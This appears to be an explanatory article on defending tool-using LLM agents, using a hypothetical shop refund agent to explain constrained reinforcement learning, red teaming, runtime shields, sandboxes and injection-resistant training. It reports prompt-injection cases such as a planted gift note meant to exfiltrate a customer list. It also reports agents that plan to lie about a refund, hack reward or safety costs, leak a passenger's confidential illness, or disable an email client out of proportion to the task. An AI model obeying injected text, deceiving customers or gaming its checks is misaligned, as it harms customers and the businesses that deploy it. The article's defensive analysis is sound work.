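# Constrained optimisation, red teaming, runtime shielding and sandboxing for LLM agents

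## What can go wrong with a tool-using agent, and where each defence acts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that can choose and carry out actions over several steps, using tools such as an email account, a database, a payment system or a place to run code. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe agents as hybrid software, part ordinary program and part AI model. The ordinary part does what its programmers wrote. Most problems start with the model, which chooses what the ordinary part does next based on whatever text it has been given.

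Four defences against that trouble recur in the research. Constrained optimisation trains the agent, or has it plan, to get the highest reward it can while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Red teaming is attacking one's own system to find out how it fails. A runtime shield checks each action the agent proposes and allows, blocks or changes it before it takes effect. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials the agent's actions can reach. The four act at different times and on different things, so even a good sandbox is the wrong defence against bad refunds.

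### A refund agent and its loop

Suppose an online shop puts a refund agent in charge of its customer-service inbox. The agent has four tools, and the permissions in its first version were set carelessly.

| Tool | What the agent does with it | What the first version permits |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Reads customers' messages | Every message and attachment in the inbox |
| `look_up_order` | Fetches an order record | Every customer's orders, with names, addresses and free-text notes |
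| `issue_refund` | Pays money back | Any order, any amount, any card, with no approval |
| `run_code` | Runs scripts that write the weekly refund report | A company server with open internet access |

The shop has also written rules that allow refunds only for goods that arrived damaged, within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid, and to the card used for the purchase. For now these rules exist only in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the payment system enforces them.

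Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something. The refund agent has two of each. Kim and colleagues also rate agents on seven dimensions of flexibility and find that more flexibility generally gives an attacker more ways to attack. The refund agent is at the most flexible end of at least two dimensions, because it reads text from anybody and can act as well as answer.

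*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into five recurring steps: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her kettle came with a cracked lid. The agent perceives the email, whose text joins the shop's instructions in the model's context (the text it works from). It plans to find the order, check the delivery date and give a refund if the rules allow. It acts by making a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, such as `look_up_order(order="4417")`. The record comes back as more text, so the agent perceives and plans again before it calls `issue_refund` for $38. When it reflects, it compares the results with its goal. If order 4417 turns out to be for a toaster, a well-built agent stops at this step and asks a member of staff. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of what it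 saw, the calls it made and their results.

Learning mostly happens outside the task itself. Qi and colleagues define it as any update to the policy (the trained model's way of choosing actions), memory, stored reference material, prompt templates or tool descriptions. The refund agent learns between tasks, when the shop's developers review old trajectories and retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. The loop is useful for locating failures, but Qi and colleagues do not present it as a blueprint that every agent must follow.

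### Why a mistake costs more than a wrong answer in a chat

The Russian outlet Championat, in *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, retells a British shop owner's story about a chatbot that could only answer questions. A customer spent an hour drawing it into talk about percentages and acting impressed, until it made up a discount code for 25%, and later raised the discount to 80%. The customer used the code to place an order worth £8,000 and threatened to sue, and the owner cancelled the order by hand. In this second-hand account, the owner could still step in because the chatbot couldn't move money. If it had had the refund agent's payment tool, the money would have left during the conversation.

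Wrong answers in a chat can also cost a business money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers leaving businesses to pay for answers their chatbots made up. But somebody usually has to read a chatbot's answer and act on it before it does damage, whereas an agent can do damage without anybody reading its output.

*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers, attributes the difference to delegated authority, meaning that the agent chooses actions and uses permissions on behalf of a person or an organisation. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) connects this with the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an outsider induces a program to misuse its legitimate authority. The refund agent is an example, because customers who cannot access the payment system can still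 write to an agent that can. *Confused Deputies in Slack* (Beede) reports the same flaw in a month-long red-team exercise against two workplace assistants in real use. The assistants carried out requests with the broad permissions of a service account instead of the requesting employee's narrower permissions.

Longer tasks are more likely to go wrong. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. Real steps are not independent, and Xu and colleagues explain that this makes matters worse because an early mistake stays in the context the model uses for later decisions. If the agent misreads an order number, it then uses the wrong number for the refund, the note on the order and the weekly report. The shop may recover a mistaken $38 refund with some effort, but it cannot take back a customer's address that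 the agent has sent to a stranger.

### Four sources of harm

Qi and colleagues divide the dangers into attackers and failures without malice. For the refund agent, it helps to split attackers into hostile users and hostile content, and failures without malice into honest error and the wrong aim. Their list of attackers also includes insiders and compromised suppliers. A supplier's tampered tool description reaches the agent as hostile content, while an insider with administrator access can often bypass the agent.

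A hostile user directly asks the agent for something he has no right to. He may claim that the $38 kettle cost $380, say he is the shop's new manager and authorise the refund himself, or reword his request until the agent complies. Many such stories circulate, and some are fake. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that an internal investigation found no evidence for a viral story that McDonald's assistant debugged Python code for customers. The article also describes a real case in which users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to ignore its restrictions between late 2025 and early 2026.

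In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Suppose a stranger places a $4 order and types into the gift-note field that the weekly report is incomplete until the customer list has been sent to a certain web address. Days later, the refund agent reads the week's orders to write its report. The gift note is now in the same text as the shop's own rules, and the agent has a tool that runs code with internet access, which it could use to send the list.

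Xu and colleagues argue that injections work because agents put instructions, emails and tool results into a single context, and the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell who wrote which words or whose words have authority. They cite security analyses which conclude that this weakness may be permanent and that designers should therefore aim for systems that stay safe when an injection gets through.

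SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* describes the closest real parallel to the refund agent. A security researcher used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one in use at the consultancy McKinsey. He sent it emails containing instructions, and it mailed back the contents of a customer database without any employee clicking on anything. He said such agents often filter what comes in and what goes out, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools." *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own account, counts more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that an attacker could find on the internet. It lists the flaw as fixed, meaning that this particular injection no longer works, but it doesn't claim that every injection would fail.

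In an inbox, hostile users and hostile content overlap, since one email can contain both a lie and an injected instruction. The distinction still matters because the two cause different failures. Better facts can help an agent that believed a lie, but not one that obeyed an injection, because that agent is wrong about whose instructions it is following.

An agent can do harm through honest error, without an attacker. For example, the refund agent calls `issue_refund`, the payment system times out after sending the money, and the agent tries again and pays twice. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, let a Claude model run a small real shop. In the first phase, according to Anthropic, it sold goods such as tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* adds that it turned down $100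 for drinks that cost $15, and that employees persuaded it to give them discounts, which is closer to the hostile user case. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is now several generations old, so the episode is better evidence of the kind of error agents make than of how often they make it today.

Some errors are actions out of proportion to the task. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, includes an agent that tried to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. Attackers can also exploit honest errors. Kim and colleagues describe how models writing code invent software package names, and how attackers register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often. The refund agent's report script could install one of these packages.

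The remaining failure is an agent that pursues the wrong aim or goes beyond its instructions. The best-known form is reward hacking. Training adjusts an agent to increase a numerical score, the reward, which never captures everything its designers care about. An agent hacks the reward when it finds a way to score highly that defeats the designers' purpose. Suppose the shop rewards the refund agent for complaints that close without a second email. The agent can score well by refunding everybody or, for a week or two, by falsely telling customers that their money is on its way.

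Andon Labs observed something like this pull in a simulated business that scores a model on its money balance after 365 days. A slide from AI Engineer's World's Fair conference (AI Engineer, 2026) shows Claude Opus 4.6 considering whether to withhold a $3.50 refund it had promised a customer. The model reasons that every dollar counts and plans to tell her that the payment went through, then calls that dishonest. It leans towards keeping the money again because she will probably give up, then estimates that answering more of her emails would cost more than $3.50.

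An agent can also pursue the right goal too aggressively. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked six current models to get a refund for a cancelled journey after the claim deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one MP's office. Fable 5.1 learned from a confidential email that the passenger's mother was ill and told five organisations about it. Opus 5.5, with the same instruction, sent eight messages in twelve weeks. Each model ran only once, and the instruction included the words "I don't care what it takes", so the results are weak evidence of which model is safest, but they do show how much a loosely worded request leaves to the model. The 2026 incidents in which agents under test attacked outside systems are far more serious. Axios' *Your agents can be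 hacked by other agents* (2026) rightly distinguishes agents that act in unintended ways from agents that somebody has hacked.

### Two meanings of "stage"

The grouping of constrained optimisation, red teaming, runtime shielding and sandboxing comes from Qi and colleagues, who name the four as examples of "stage-targeted mitigations" and call their lists illustrative. They place constrained optimisation at the Plan stage, shields and sandboxing at Act, and red teaming at Reflect. They list other mitigations for Perceive, such as stripping suspected instructions out of incoming text, and for Learn, such as trying an update on a small part of the live traffic first.

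"Stage" here means a step in the agent's loop. It is easy to confuse with time in the system's life (before deployment, in training, at runtime, and afterwards), which Qi and colleagues also use to sort safeguards. The refund agent repeats its loop hundreds of times a day. The shop trains it in March, tests it in April and deploys it in May, and repeats this process only for a new version.

Constrained optimisation does most of its work in March. It belongs to Plan because the result appears there: in May, the agent leans towards plans with a low safety cost, the number that training assigned to unsafe behaviour. (A planner can also respect such a limit while the agent is running, for instance as a cap on spending across a task.)

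Red teaming fits the loop less well, because the refund agent does not attack itself between emails. Placing it at Reflect makes sense only because Qi and colleagues let that step include the operators' examination of the agent as well as the agent's examination of itself. In their account of the system's life, they put red teaming before deployment, where most people would expect it. The shop does it in April and repeats it after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

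Shields and sandboxes both belong to Act and to operation. A shield decides on a tool call before it takes effect, while a sandbox limits the action as it runs. The shop has to build both before May and should ideally have the sandbox ready for April's attacks.

| Defence | What it changes | Step in the loop | Time in the system's life | Harms it addresses | Harms it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
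| Constrained optimisation | The agent's tendencies | Plan | Training, mainly | Wrong aim and honest error, as far as the safety cost measures them | Hostile users and content unlike anything in training; any harm missing from the cost |
| Red teaming | The developer's knowledge | Reflect | Testing before release, and after changes | Can expose all four, especially hostile users and hostile content | Stops none of them until somebody acts on the findings; misses attacks that nobody tried |
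| Runtime shield | The single action | Act, before the call takes effect | Operation | Any of the four, when the harm shows in the proposed call | A permitted call made for a bad reason |
| Sandbox | The reach of the action | Act, while the action runs | Operation, and during tests | Any of the four, when the harm needs files, networks or credentials outside the bounds | Harm through a tool the agent must have, such as a wrong refund |

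Qi and colleagues stress that such measures complement rather than replace one another, as the gift note illustrates. Training may make the agent less inclined to obey the note, a shield may block the script that sends the customer list, and if the script does run, it fails in a sandbox without internet access. None of the defences in the table catches the customer who lies about a cracked lid, because his date is right, his amount is $38, and the refund goes to the card that paid. The shop can ask for a photograph or accept the loss.

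The sandbox row also depends heavily on the details of the sandbox. A buyer who is told only that the refund agent runs in one learns almost nothing about how well it is contained. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of agents' vulnerabilities and containment, argues that a claim of isolation is meaningful only if it states the configuration, the agent's privileges, the permitted egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) and the attacks the sandbox was meant to withstand.

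### Other ways to divide the defences

Other surveys from 2026 classify defences differently. Xu and colleagues use three layers. The interface layer filters inputs, the core layer protects memory and tools, and the runtime layer monitors and corrects the trajectory. They put sandboxing and least privilege (giving the agent only the permissions its current task needs) in the core layer, so defences that Qi and colleagues group under Act are split between two layers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps them together, placing access control and isolation in one class of execution-level defences. Kim and colleagues sort defences by type of engineering, into runtime protection, secure design, identity and access management, and the hardening of single components. Their table of defences omits red teaming, which is reasonable because red teaming does not itself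 block attacks.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a finer grid, with fifteen types of defence across seven layers and four classes of timing, but it sorts only fifteen papers into them, which is little evidence for so many categories. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) returns to three layers and repeats a more useful observation from an earlier survey, that robustness rises as defences restrict the authority of the system around the model. For the refund agent, the first thing to restrict would be the "any amount, any card" entry in its table of permissions.

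Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, classify weaknesses rather than defences, grouping them into perception, brain, action and interaction. Of the 85 papers they reviewed, published between 2023 and 2025, about 66% dealt with perception, which includes prompt injection, and only 4.7% with action, which includes tool misuse and escape from sandboxes. Shields and sandboxes protect against weaknesses in action, so anyone choosing between them had the least research to draw on, at least until the end of 2025.

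## Training an agent under explicit safety limits

In March, before the refund agent answers any customers, the shop can train it to settle as many cases as possible while keeping forbidden refunds below a stated level. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to Eitan Altman's work in 1999. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A CMDP also assigns each action a safety cost and limits the total the agent may accumulate.

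### Reward, cost and limit

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem like this, here with a single cost:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

π is the policy. At step t, sₜ is the state, which for the refund agent means everything in its context, and aₜ is the action, usually a tool call. The reward r goes up when the agent settles a case, and the safety cost c goes up when it does something the shop wants to limit. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. In a task of a dozen steps, the shop can set it to 1 and add everything up. E is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce, given the mix of customers and tool results it encounters. So J(π) is the average reward per task, J_c(π) is the average safety cost per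 task, and d is the highest average cost the shop will accept. The shop can also define several costs, each with its own limit.

With an explicit limit d, the designer sets the acceptable amount of harm and training finds the penalty weight λ. A simpler method is to fix λ in advance and train the agent on r − λc, but that sum doesn't contain d, so it doesn't enforce the limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models, reports that under a fixed weight, a trajectory that exceeds the cost budget still comes out ahead if its reward is high enough, and that the outcome is sensitive to the hand-picked weight. An explicit limit is also easier to discuss. A manager can judge whether three forbidden refunds in a hundred tasks are too many, but would struggle to judge whether 1.25 is the right penalty weight.

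### Two policies and a price

Suppose training could produce only two policies. The reward is the share of cases the agent settles properly. The safety cost is the share in which it pays a refund the rules forbid, and the limit on that cost is 0.03.

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.01 | Yes, with room to spare |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.09 | No |
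| Bold for a quarter of tasks, careful for the rest | 0.825 | 0.03 | Yes, exactly |

The careful policy leaves two thirds of the allowance unused. If the agent uses the bold policy for a share p of its tasks, the average cost is 0.01 + 0.08p, which reaches the limit of 0.03 at p = 0.25. The average reward is then 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.825, the highest any mixture of the two policies can achieve within the limit.

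Subtracting a penalty of λ times the safety cost from the reward gives the careful policy a score of 0.80 − 0.01λ and the bold policy a score of 0.90 − 0.09λ. These scores are equal at λ = 1.25. With a lower λ, training produces the bold policy, which has three times the allowed safety cost. With a higher λ, it produces the careful policy, which gives up reward unnecessarily. At λ = 1.25, every mixture of the two policies scores the same, so no fixed penalty singles out the right mixture.

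A fixed penalty also becomes outdated when rewards change. If a new product line raised the bold policy's reward to 0.95, the break-even penalty would rise to 1.875, and a penalty of 1.5 that had kept the agent careful would be too low to stop it from choosing the bold policy. The limit would still allow the bold policy for at most a quarter of tasks.

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the extra reward gained per unit of loosening the limit. In the example, loosening the limit by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.0125, so the multiplier is 1.25.

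The example also shows the main weakness of this approach. In 1,000 tasks, the agent pays about 30 forbidden refunds, the number the shop agreed to. But about 22 or 23 of them come from the 250 tasks under the bold policy, where the rate of forbidden refunds is three times the limit. The CMDP allows this because J_c is an average.

### How the Lagrangian method finds the price

The Lagrangian method folds the limit into the score:

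L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training looks for the policy that maximises L when λ ≥ 0 is chosen to minimise it. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit.

In practice, training alternates between the policy and the price:

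1. Run the current policy on a batch of tasks and record the reward and the safety cost of each.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Estimate J_c from recent trajectories and update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).
4. Repeat until reward and cost settle.

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps this weight from going negative, because a negative weight would reward the agent for doing harm. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the common version, PPO-Lagrangian, which also learns to predict future reward and future cost separately, so the trainer can see which of the two a change in behaviour affects.

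With the two policies above, η = 5 and a starting price of 0, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | λ | Policy with the higher score | J_c − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Bold | +0.06 | 0.30 |
| 2–4 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | Bold | +0.06 | 1.20 after round 4 |
| 5 | 1.20 | Bold | +0.06 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.50 | Careful | −0.02 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 1.40 | Careful | −0.02 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 1.30 | Careful | −0.02 | 1.20 |
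| 9 | 1.20 | Bold | +0.06 | 1.50 |

From round 5 on, the same four rounds repeat, one bold and three careful, and the average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.03. But the shop deploys only the policy it has when training stops. If it stops after round 9, it deploys an agent whose cost is three times the limit. Real policies change gradually instead of flipping between two extremes, but the shop still has to measure the cost of the version it wants to release.

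*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) justifies the method theoretically by noting that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) have a zero duality gap, meaning that the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals that of the original. In the example, L at λ = 1.25 is 0.7875 + 1.25 × 0.03 = 0.825, which is the reward of the best mixture. The convergence guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data, which is never available in practice.

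### Safer steps and limits on the tail

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, limits how much each training update can change the policy. It considers only policies close to the current one, within a "trust region" where estimates from the current data still hold. From these it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is below the limit. In theory, this keeps costs from going far above the limit throughout training, not only at the end. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that practical versions rely on approximations, and that simpler Lagrangian methods kept to their cost limits more consistently than CPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Neither method guarantees that any single trajectory is safe.

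Another approach limits the average cost of the worst share of tasks, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average over all tasks. Suppose the safety cost is money wrongly refunded. One version of the agent overpays by $3 in every task, and another overpays by $300 in one task out of a hundred and by nothing otherwise. Both average $3, so a limit on the overall average would treat both versions the same. For the worst 5% of tasks, CVaR is $3 for the first version and $60 for the second, so a CVaR limit of $10 would rule out only the second. The drawback is that CVaR leaves less data to learn from, since the worst 5% of 1,000 tasks is only 50 tasks.

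The strictest option is a limit on every step, c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d. Kushwaha and colleagues say that such hard limits are challenging to learn and that designers often enforce them with an external filter. For the refund agent, the filter would block a tool call that would break the limit.

### Safe RLHF and the step to language models

Researchers developed most of this theory for robots and simulated control. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, extended it to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. One score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a somewhat dangerous answer can still score well if it is very helpful.

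Safe RLHF trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from both comparisons, which only rank answers, and labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero marks the boundary between them and can serve as the limit. Training then alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, using a moving average of the cost model's scores to estimate J_c. Another term in the objective keeps the language model close to its starting point so that it doesn't lose its ability to write.

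*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a version of the problem in which every possible answer must have a cost below zero. It describes this version as hard to solve with neural networks and explains that earlier work, including Safe RLHF, relaxed the requirement to a limit on the average cost. It also notes that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computing because it trains three models (reward, cost and the language model itself).

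In *BeaverTails* (2023), an early training run on Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, lowered safety costs on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The project measured those costs with its own cost model, so the result shows that training reduced the score it targeted, but it doesn't show whether people would have found the answers safer.

For an agent, the safety cost must also be calculated from its actions and their results. Safe RLHF assigns an answer's whole score at its last token, but the refund agent may do harm in the fourth of nine tool calls and then write a polite final email.

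### Turning the shop's rules into costs

| Requirement | Possible safety cost | Where the number comes from | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than the price paid | Dollars above the price | Payment log and order record | None, if the records are right |
| Refund only to the card used for the purchase | 1 for each refund to another card | Payment log and order record | None, if the records are right |
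| Check the order before paying | 1 for each unverified refund | Order of tool calls in the trajectory | The agent can look up the order and ignore what it finds |
| Keep the refund total under control | Dollars refunded per 100 tasks | Payment log | Counts deserved refunds too |
| Refund only damaged goods | 1 for each undamaged item refunded | Staff checks of a sample of returns | Slow, and most items never come back |
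| Do not mislead the customer | A rating of each email | Staff or a second language model | Depends on the rater's judgement |

The first two rows are easy to measure, so the shop shouldn't rely on training alone to enforce them. If it can compute that a refund is too large, it can refuse to pay it. Training still helps because constrained learning reduces the number of unsafe proposals that a filter has to catch, as *Physical AI* observes of robots. If an agent keeps proposing $380 refunds for $38 kettles, the filter may prevent any damage, but the agent settles few cases.

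"Do not mislead the customer" is hard for a different reason, which is that software can detect only some violations. If the agent writes that a refund is on its way and the payment log shows none, software can count the false statement. But on day 25 of a 30-day refund period, the agent could also write, politely and truthfully, that problems like this often sort themselves out within a week or two. A customer who waits could miss the deadline, but a rater who sees only the email would probably find it friendly. The shop should therefore train the agent under a limit on false statements about payments, dates and amounts, and have staff read a sample of its other statements. It shouldn't then claim that it trained the agent under a limit on misleading customers, because the limit covered only the statements that software could check.

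The refund total can rise through no fault of the agent, for example when a batch of kettles has faulty lids. A limit on that total would teach the agent to refuse refunds to customers who deserve them. The total of *undeserved* refunds is a much better training cost, and the overall total is more useful as an alarm.

### What the experiments show

There is little evidence that explicit limits make tool-using agents safer. The most direct test is *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a doctor's practice using 2,428 real consultation records. The agent can question and examine patients, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer patients to a specialist. The safety costs count the patients it treats who need a specialist and the patients it refers needlessly. A separate cost tracks spending on tests.

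The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model, with two reinforcement learning methods. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. This version combined everything into one reward. Constrained GRPO adds Lagrangian multipliers for the costs.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
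|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Needed referrals missed (201 patients) | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Needless referrals (284 patients) | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Spending on tests per patient | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO scores better than GRPO on every measure, but the difference in missed referrals is about three patients out of 201, less than the standard error of 2.2 percentage points for the untrained model. The improvement in diagnosis is more convincing than the improvement in safety. The agent still fails to refer four out of five patients who need it, which is far above any sensible limit, and Chen and colleagues describe clinically acceptable safety as unsolved. The environment also blocked actions that made no sense at a given stage, so the agent never had to learn to avoid them.

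Results on learned constraints are more encouraging but come from chat rather than agent tasks. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) collected the internal activations of three models on safe and unsafe text and fitted a flat-sided region around the safe ones, with each face acting as one learned constraint. If the activations leave this region while the model is writing, the method moves them back inside with the smallest change it can find. In tests against nine kinds of attack, the method had lower attack success rates than most of the six rival defences, and the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not drop.

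*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) aims more directly at agents. Its method infers both the reward and the safety costs from examples of good and bad behaviour, and uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) to prepare the agent for changed conditions. In a text-based navigation game, the trained agent broke fewer limits after the danger zones moved. This is a proof of concept, far removed from tasks such as managing an inbox.

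Other researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and enforce the limit at inference time, while the model is producing its answer. The system in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a safety budget d and subtracts the safety cost of each piece of text as the model produces it. The system searches over several possible continuations, and any that exhausts the budget gets such a bad score that the search drops it. A small additional network uses the model's internal state to predict how each continuation will turn out.

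Ji and colleagues reached a safety rate of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. They prove that an exact solution is safe with probability one, so Alpaca's remaining 9% is a fair measure of the gap between the theorem and the working system. The proof also takes the cost function as given. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) likewise keeps the model frozen and trades off reward against cost in the choice of words. Both systems deal with text. With tool calls, the search would have to compare *proposed* calls before any of them ran, because it can't undo a refund the way it can discard a sentence.

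Budgets for tool use are the most practical kind of limit, but stating a budget in the prompt does not reliably enforce it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested this by counting the calls models made under a stated budget. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still systematically overspent, some even when a call cost more than $50. When the prompt only implied a cost, every model failed to regulate its use. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats staying within budget as a planning problem and puts the budget and a price list in the agent's context from the start. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) trains language models to keep to a budget of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and gives the reward only if the whole attempt stays within budget. Tokens are easy to count and running out of them harms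 nobody, so success with token budgets is little evidence that agents can be trained to keep to limits on harm.

Several of the better results for agents come from training without an explicit limit. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, take trajectories in which an agent failed, have the same agent propose repairs, and keep those that pass checks for security, usefulness and excessive refusal. Compared with strong baselines, this cut the attack success rate by 33.5% and compliance with harmful requests by 82.6%. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) combines safe tool use and well-judged refusal in one reward for the whole trajectory. These agents may well be safer than the clinical one, but nobody set a value of d for them, so a buyer has no limit to check them against.

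### Training against injected instructions

Training models to resist prompt injection is a separate line of work that also usually sets no explicit limit. It uses preference data in which each example has an input containing an injected instruction, a good answer that ignores the instruction, and a bad answer that follows it. The model learns to make the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely. Because this training has no constrained quantity J_c and no limit d, it produces only a tendency to ignore injected instructions, and someone has to measure the strength of that tendency afterwards.

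The best recent result comes from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which started from Meta-SecAlign, until then the strongest defence of this kind, and found two faults. First, Meta-SecAlign was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards the model for preferring the good answer but holds it close to the original model. This keeps the model useful, but also holds it close to the original's tendency to obey injections. Second, Meta-SecAlign was trained on weak, ready-made attacks.

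SecPO keeps the anchor but changes the input given to the original model. An ideal model would respond to an email with an injection exactly as the original responds to the same email without it. The researchers add the injections themselves during training, so they also have the clean text and can pull the new model towards the original model's response to it. In the formula, π_undef(y | x_clean) replaces π_undef(y | x_inj), where π_undef is the original, undefended model, y is an answer, and x_clean and x_inj are the inputs without and with the injection.

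To train the agent against stronger attacks, a second language model acts as the attacker. In each round it proposes eight injections, a third model judges how far each one got, and the attacker improves the best of them. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the winning injection goes into the training data. The process took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers then reused the stored attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight processors.

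| Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacker has 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, fixed strong injections | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, utility without attacks | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The first two rows give attack success rates. AgentDojo and DTaP-Bench test tool-using agents, and the result is more impressive because the training data contained no agent tasks. The 8.8% is the share of tasks in which at least one of 800 attempts worked, or about 7 of the 80 tasks tested. All the AgentDojo figures come from runs with a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request.

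SecPO suits the refund agent only if the shop applies it with care. The method assumes that software marks which text the model should trust, and it doesn't cover dishonest users or cases where the agent should follow instructions in the data. Trusted and untrusted text are hard to separate in the shop's inbox, because a refund email is both the customer's request and untrusted text. The shop would have to supply its own instruction ("decide this case by the rules") as the trusted part and put the whole email in the untrusted part, as evidence of what the customer wants. Even then, the model couldn't distinguish the woman with the cracked lid from the man lying about one. Chen and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning mode and left reasoning models for future work.

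### Where limits fail, and what helps

Every limit depends on how its cost is defined, and an agent can learn to keep that cost low without being safe. If the shop counts a refund as verified whenever `look_up_order` came first, the agent may learn to look up the order, ignore the result and pay. This is reward hacking of the safety cost. The shop can fix it by comparing the payment with the order record instead of checking the sequence of calls. It should also keep one measure out of training, such as a weekly staff review of 50 random trajectories. If the trained cost falls but the staff find as many problems as before, the cost is wrong. The clinical benchmark is a decent example to follow. It checks referrals directly against the doctors' records and uses a language model to judge only diagnosis and treatment, and two senior physicians largely agreed with that judge.

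CVaR alone does not fix the problems with limiting average cost. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that low-cost early steps can offset a dangerous ending, and good trajectories can offset bad ones. Suppose the refund agent has misread an order number. Its expected remaining cost is now high, but thousands of uneventful tasks keep the average low. Gan and Mandal require the expected remaining cost to stay within a limit after every history the agent can reach, so this case alone would violate the limit.

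They also prove that the best policy may need to remember how it reached its present state. That fits language models, which carry their history in their context, but the algorithm needs a finite list of states and known probabilities, which an inbox doesn't have. The shop can still apply the idea approximately by checking the agent's expected cost from difficult points partway through a task as well as from the start. It can also set separate limits for groups of tasks, such as refunds above $200, so that good results on small refunds can't offset bad results on large ones.

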